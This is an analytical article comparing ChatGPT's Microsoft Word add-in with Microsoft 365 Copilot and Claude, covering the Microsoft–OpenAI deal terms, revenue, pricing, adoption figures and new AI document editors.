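Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and had invested about $13.75 billion in total by October 2025. A restructuring that month gave it 27% of the company, then worth $135 billion, according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI grants Microsoft $135 billion stake in overhaul*. *Microsoft generó u$s10.000 millones con OpenAI en un trimestre*, in the Argentine newspaper Ámbito, reports that the stake has been shrinking since.

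Microsoft also uses OpenAI's models in Microsoft 365 Copilot, though it no longer relies on them alone. In September 2026 Copilot ran mainly on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The Straits Times' *Microsoft integrates Word, Excel deeper into Copilot*. Microsoft had announced its own models in June, but they powered only a few products, such as GitHub's coding assistant.

Finally, Microsoft owns Word, the programming interface that add-ins need and the store that distributes them. ChatGPT reaches Word through this system, as does Anthropic's Claude, and a recent fault in Claude's add-in shows why that matters. Anthropic reported in *Claude for Microsoft 365 add-in missing for some users* (2026) that on 24 November 2026 the add-in was disappearing from Word, Excel and PowerPoint for people signed in to Office with a personal Microsoft account. Those users had no way to open Claude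 in Word, though the rest of Claude still worked. Anthropic gave no cause in its first notice, so the fault may have been its own.

### The terms since April 2026

Microsoft and OpenAI announced their current agreement in a joint statement on 27 April 2026 (Microsoft, 2026; OpenAI, *Next Phase of Microsoft Partnership*). The agreement loosened the terms of October 2025, several of which had depended on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that outperforms people at most economically useful tasks.

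| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | A share of revenue until a panel confirms AGI | The same percentage through 2030, up to a total cap, whatever OpenAI's technology achieves |
| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | A share of revenue | No share of revenue |
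| Cloud computing | OpenAI's API only on Microsoft's Azure until AGI | Azure comes first, but OpenAI can sell all its products on any cloud |

The companies didn't mention Office or add-ins in the statement, so OpenAI probably distributes ChatGPT for Word under the same Marketplace rules as any other developer.

Under the April terms, OpenAI no longer gets a revenue share when a company buys Copilot, even if Copilot uses an OpenAI model, while Microsoft still gets part of the money when a company buys ChatGPT. OpenAI may earn something from Copilot under undisclosed arrangements, but the terms gave it a good reason to sell to office workers itself.

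Neither company has confirmed the percentage. Ámbito repeats reports that it is 20%. If that is correct and the share applies to subscriptions, Microsoft would get $4 of each $20 monthly payment for ChatGPT Plus until OpenAI reached the cap.

### What Microsoft gains and risks

Microsoft earned $24.1 billion from OpenAI in the financial year that ended in June 2026. It earned another $10 billion in the following three months, almost 11% of its revenue for the quarter. These sums combine the revenue share with OpenAI's payments for cloud computing, and Ámbito says nobody outside the companies knows how much comes from each.

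Microsoft had a little over 20 million paying Copilot users in April 2026. Even if all of them had paid the full price of $30 a month, Copilot would have earned about $7.2 billion a year, less than a third of what Microsoft got from OpenAI. Microsoft doesn't necessarily profit when it loses a Copilot customer to ChatGPT, because OpenAI would buy most of the computing power it gets from Microsoft even without a Word add-in, and Microsoft spends heavily to supply it. But Microsoft would risk a valuable relationship if it tried to keep ChatGPT out of Word.

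Rival add-ins also give people a reason to keep Word. Someone who prefers ChatGPT to Copilot can use it without leaving Office, and Microsoft still gets paid for the subscription.

Microsoft can also sell companies tools to control other developers' AI. Its Agent 365 product lets administrators monitor AI agents and limit what they can do. OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Meta's Muse are adopting an approach that combines Agent 365 with Windows, according to Mint's *Microsoft posts blockbuster quarterly results riding on AI boom*. These agents run on a computer, and the Mint report doesn't mention Word add-ins, but the commercial logic is similar.

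Allowing ChatGPT in Word fits how Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, describes the company. *Microsoft CEO Nadella Touts AI Model Choice, Resilience* (Millward, 2026) reports that on a July 2026 earnings call he presented Microsoft's products as the best place to use any company's models and called models "an input". In September he told customers that they should be able to switch between models, which would be awkward advice to give while blocking ChatGPT from Word.

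Microsoft risks losing Copilot sales to companies that have ChatGPT in Word. Over time, employees may also get used to asking ChatGPT first. If OpenAI later gives them a good enough place to write, they may need Word less, and Microsoft could lose Office subscriptions as well.

### ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude in Word

Anthropic offered an assistant in Word before OpenAI did. It released a beta of Claude for Word in April 2026, at first only to Team and Enterprise customers, according to Mint's *Anthropic brings Claude AI to Microsoft Word*.

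| | ChatGPT | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company data | Through connected apps such as Outlook and SharePoint (September 2026) | Built-in access to mail, meetings, chats and files with a paid licence (November 2026) | Shares context with Claude in Excel and PowerPoint (April 2026) |
| Depth in Word | Drafts, edits and formats from a sidebar, with no documented tracked-changes mode (September 2026) | Part of Word, with added skills for tasks such as legal work (September 2026) | Edits from a sidebar, with optional tracked changes and replies to comments (April 2026) |
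| Administrator control | One switch in the ChatGPT workspace and one in Microsoft 365 (September 2026) | Microsoft 365 permissions and labels, and rules about which models employees can use (November 2026) | Installation through Microsoft 365 (April 2026), and blocking of labelled files (later in 2026) |
| Models | GPT-5.6 Luna, Terra and Sol, and GPT-6 Astra (November 2026) | OpenAI's and Anthropic's (November 2026) | Anthropic's (April 2026) |
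| Price | Free with limits (September 2026), or $20 a month for Plus (April 2026) | $30 per user a month (September 2026) | Part of the Team and Enterprise plans (April 2026) |

Claude had the best-documented tools for reviewing a contract. Besides its tracked-changes mode, it can work through a colleague's comments one at a time, editing each passage and replying with what it changed. Its answers about a document link to the clauses they came from. But during the beta, Anthropic warned against using it for final client documents or court filings unless a person checked the result.

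Copilot's biggest advantage for administrators is that it follows the rules their company has already set in Microsoft 365. Many companies put sensitivity labels, such as "Confidential", on their files to control who can open them and what people can do with them. Microsoft says Copilot follows these labels. Anthropic lets companies stop Claude from reading files with particular labels, but *Block files and email by sensitivity label, now generally available* says this works only "on a best-effort basis". A company that can't accept Claude occasionally reading a blocked file would need another safeguard.

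Copilot also offers models from both OpenAI and Anthropic. By default, a feature called Auto picks the model for each task, weighing quality, speed and cost. Spataro (2026), Microsoft's marketing chief for workplace AI, writes in the announcement *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite* that employees can choose the model themselves if their company allows it. A Copilot customer can therefore use OpenAI's technology in Word without a ChatGPT account, so the choice between ChatGPT and Copilot depends less on the model than on the data and tools around it.

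Other companies want the same users. Google had its Gemini assistant in Google Docs by September 2025, and xAI has also entered the market with Grok.

### What each one costs

Individuals may get more for their money from Microsoft. In October 2025 it introduced Microsoft 365 Premium, which combines the Office apps in its family plan with Copilot for $19.99 a month, according to Mint's *Satya Nadella highlights 5 big AI innovations across Microsoft 365* (2025). ChatGPT Plus costs $20 a month and doesn't include Word. But it includes the other features of a ChatGPT subscription, so someone who uses ChatGPT often and Word rarely might still prefer it.

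Small companies pay less than $30 for Copilot. Microsoft announced a version for them in November 2025 at $21 per user a month, according to Neowin's *Microsoft 365 users get free Copilot Chat integration*. A firm of 50 people would pay $1,050 a month on top of Office. The same firm might pay between $690 and $4,300 a month in token costs for 10,000 requests with ChatGPT in Word. Copilot's price is easier to predict, but the firm pays it even for employees who never open Copilot.

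Copilot isn't entirely flat-rate, because Microsoft charges for its more advanced agents by use. Millward (2026) reports in *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* that Microsoft planned to turn on this billing by default for Copilot Business, the small-company version, from 1 December 2026, with a monthly limit of 4,000 credits per user that can be lowered to zero. A company that wants only the fixed price should check that setting.

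Microsoft also offers a version of Copilot at no extra cost to Microsoft 365 customers. It began adding this version, Copilot Chat, to Word and other Office apps in September 2025 (Kumari, 2025, *Microsoft 365 apps get free Copilot Chat integration*). Copilot Chat can draft text and answer questions about the open file, so for many people the free ChatGPT add-in competes with a free assistant they don't have to install.

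### Reaching people where they already write

The first argument for OpenAI's approach is that few Office customers had bought Copilot. In January 2026 Microsoft had 450 million paid Microsoft 365 seats but only 15 million paid Copilot seats, according to Storyboard18's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says Copilot usage is rising*, so 29 out of every 30 Office seats had no Copilot licence. OpenAI can offer ChatGPT to these customers without asking them to change their file format, templates or the way they share work with clients.

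Many Word users may already know ChatGPT. Mint reported in October 2025 that 82% of employees in a Microsoft survey were experimenting with outside AI tools. Microsoft cited the figure to promote Copilot as a safer alternative, and it may include people who tried a tool only once. Still, OpenAI can build on employees' habit of bringing their own AI tools to work.

EMARKETER's *OpenAI's productivity tools could step on Microsoft's, Google's territory*, a forecast written before the October 2025 restructuring, suggested that OpenAI might have to win over individual employees because many companies were too attached to their existing software. A free add-in suits that strategy where the employer's settings allow it.

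The best argument for Copilot is that people writing work documents often need information stored elsewhere. Suppose the consultancy's client has agreed by email to a lower fee and asked in a meeting for a later start date. Someone updating section 4 of the proposal needs both facts. With a paid licence, Copilot can look for them in the company's mail and meeting records. With ChatGPT, the user has to connect the right apps, if the administrator allows them, or find the facts and paste them in.

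Microsoft calls the system that does this Work IQ. According to Spataro, Microsoft 365 customers add 90 billion emails, 15 billion Teams messages and 10 billion files every week. He argues that giving a model access to all this isn't enough, because the hard part is picking out what matters for the task, and he says Work IQ does that better than ordinary programming interfaces can. That is a sales claim, but the problem is real, since an assistant that finds last month's fee instead of yesterday's will confidently put the wrong fee in a proposal.

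This advantage matters more for some tasks than others. Shortening a section or correcting its grammar doesn't require access to anyone's inbox, and neither did the two tasks in TechRadar's side-by-side review. ChatGPT's connected apps also reduce Copilot's advantage. People using the free Copilot Chat in Word don't get the full benefit of Work IQ, because searching across mail, meetings and shared files requires the paid licence. So Copilot is strongest for companies that keep nearly all their work in Microsoft 365 and are willing to pay for the licence.

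### What the adoption figures show

Copilot is growing quickly. Its paid users rose from 15 million in January 2026 to more than 20 million in April, when Nadella said people used it as much each week as Outlook, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says AI success is "more about getting intense users"*. At the end of October, Microsoft said daily users had risen by nearly 50% in three months and more than fivefold in a year. The number of customers with over 50,000 Copilot seats had grown more than eightfold. But Microsoft didn't give a new total, as Millward pointed out, so we can't tell how many people use Copilot now.

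These figures partly support both arguments. Even 20 million is only about 4% of the January total of Office seats, which leaves OpenAI plenty of people to reach. But large companies were buying far more Copilot seats, and they have the most internal mail, meetings and files to search. They may have bought Copilot for other reasons, such as security rules or a discount. A paid seat also doesn't show that anyone uses it, and Microsoft doesn't report how much of Copilot's use is in Word.

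OpenAI doesn't seem to have published any usage figures for ChatGPT in Word, so nobody outside the company can yet tell whether the add-in has reached many workers who didn't already pay for ChatGPT. Marketplace ratings don't show how many people use it in Word, because most people never rate an add-in and ChatGPT's single listing also covers Excel and PowerPoint. EMARKETER put ChatGPT's app downloads at more than 900 million and Copilot's at 79 million, but those figures are over a year old and include people who use ChatGPT for recipes or homework.

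### OpenAI builds its own editors

On 29 September 2026, twelve days after bringing ChatGPT to Word, OpenAI launched Pages, which could replace Word for some jobs. People can turn a conversation into a document, start from a template or begin writing. They can edit the text themselves or ask ChatGPT to revise it and add charts. Colleagues can work and comment on the same Page, each using their own ChatGPT, and sharing a Page doesn't reveal anyone's private chats.

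Pages belongs to Space, an area of ChatGPT where people keep a project's documents and files together. On 16 October OpenAI added Slides, which lets several people edit a presentation at the same time. EMARKETER had said OpenAI would need shared editing and file storage to compete with Office, and these products supply both.

OpenAI offers Pages and Slides only to eligible Pro, Business and Enterprise users. Free, Go and Plus subscribers do get ChatGPT in Word, so for most individuals the add-in is still the way to work on a shared document with ChatGPT. OpenAI also expects people to keep using Microsoft's formats. Slides can export a presentation to PowerPoint, though OpenAI didn't mention a Word export when it announced Pages.

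OpenAI's ChatGPT Work agent is another way to produce a Word file without opening Word. The user describes the document, attaches source material and says what must not change. In OpenAI's desktop app, they can then open the file beside the conversation, select a passage and ask for a revision. *Creating and editing documents, spreadsheets, and presentations with ChatGPT Work*, published by OpenAI, also describes saving a format for reuse. The consultancy could turn its best proposal into a template that ChatGPT fills in for each new client.

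In Pages and ChatGPT Work, people start with a conversation and produce a document from it, while in the Word add-in they start with a document and use ChatGPT when they need it. Selling both makes sense while OpenAI doesn't know which people will prefer. The add-in also introduces Word users to ChatGPT, which has its own editor outside Word.

### Microsoft puts Word inside Copilot

Microsoft, too, was combining Office with an AI assistant. After three years of adding Copilot to its Office apps, it announced on 25 September 2026 that it would also put Word, Excel and PowerPoint inside the Copilot app. TechRadar's *The new Microsoft Copilot app is getting the full Office experience* called this a major shift in strategy. Customers in Microsoft's early-access programme got the feature first, and the company made it generally available on 17 November, at its Ignite conference.

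A user can now ask Copilot for a document, which opens beside the conversation. They can edit it by hand, ask for changes or bring in colleagues, whose edits appear as they type. The file is an ordinary Word document saved on OneDrive, and it keeps the company's permissions and labels. Users who prefer the full Word program can continue working on the same file there, according to TecnoAndroid's *Microsoft Copilot integra Word, Excel e PowerPoint nella chat* (2026).

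Jacob Andreou, the executive in charge of Copilot, contrasted Microsoft's "full-blown Office" with the "simplified document viewers" that competitors had added to their products. Creating files this way uses no extra credits with a paid Copilot licence, and TuttoTech's *Copilot diventa il centro del lavoro* (2026) reports that Microsoft presented this as a difference from rival AI tools. Microsoft hasn't promised the same to users of the free version.

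Nadella told the Ignite audience that "apps are just plugins to Copilot", according to ITPro's *Microsoft wants to make Copilot the 'new OS for work'*. Microsoft now calls Copilot's opening screen the "starting place for work" (*Home*, 2026). If people use it that way, they will start their day in Copilot and open Word from there.

Microsoft could weaken ChatGPT in Word without removing it, by persuading people to start their documents in Copilot instead. People see ChatGPT's button when they open a document in Word. Someone who does all their writing inside Copilot already has an assistant beside the page, and it isn't clear whether outside add-ins work there at all.

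Both companies expect more work to begin with a request to an assistant, but they differ more on where the result should be kept. Microsoft can let the Word window matter less as long as the file stays in Microsoft 365, where Microsoft's permissions, storage and search all apply. In its September announcement, reprinted in IT-Online's *Microsoft debuts new Copilot app* (2026), Microsoft said that documents, spreadsheets and presentations "aren't going anywhere", even as it encouraged employees to build their own small apps. OpenAI doesn't have that control over the file, so it needs teams to keep their work in Space.

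For now, Word documents are likely to remain in use despite both plans, at least for work that leaves the company. The consultancy might draft its proposal in Copilot or ChatGPT, but the client's lawyer will probably still return it as a Word file full of tracked changes. Someone then has to work out what the lawyer changed and decide how to respond. An assistant inside Word is most useful at that stage, and a new editor in ChatGPT won't help much unless the lawyer uses it too.
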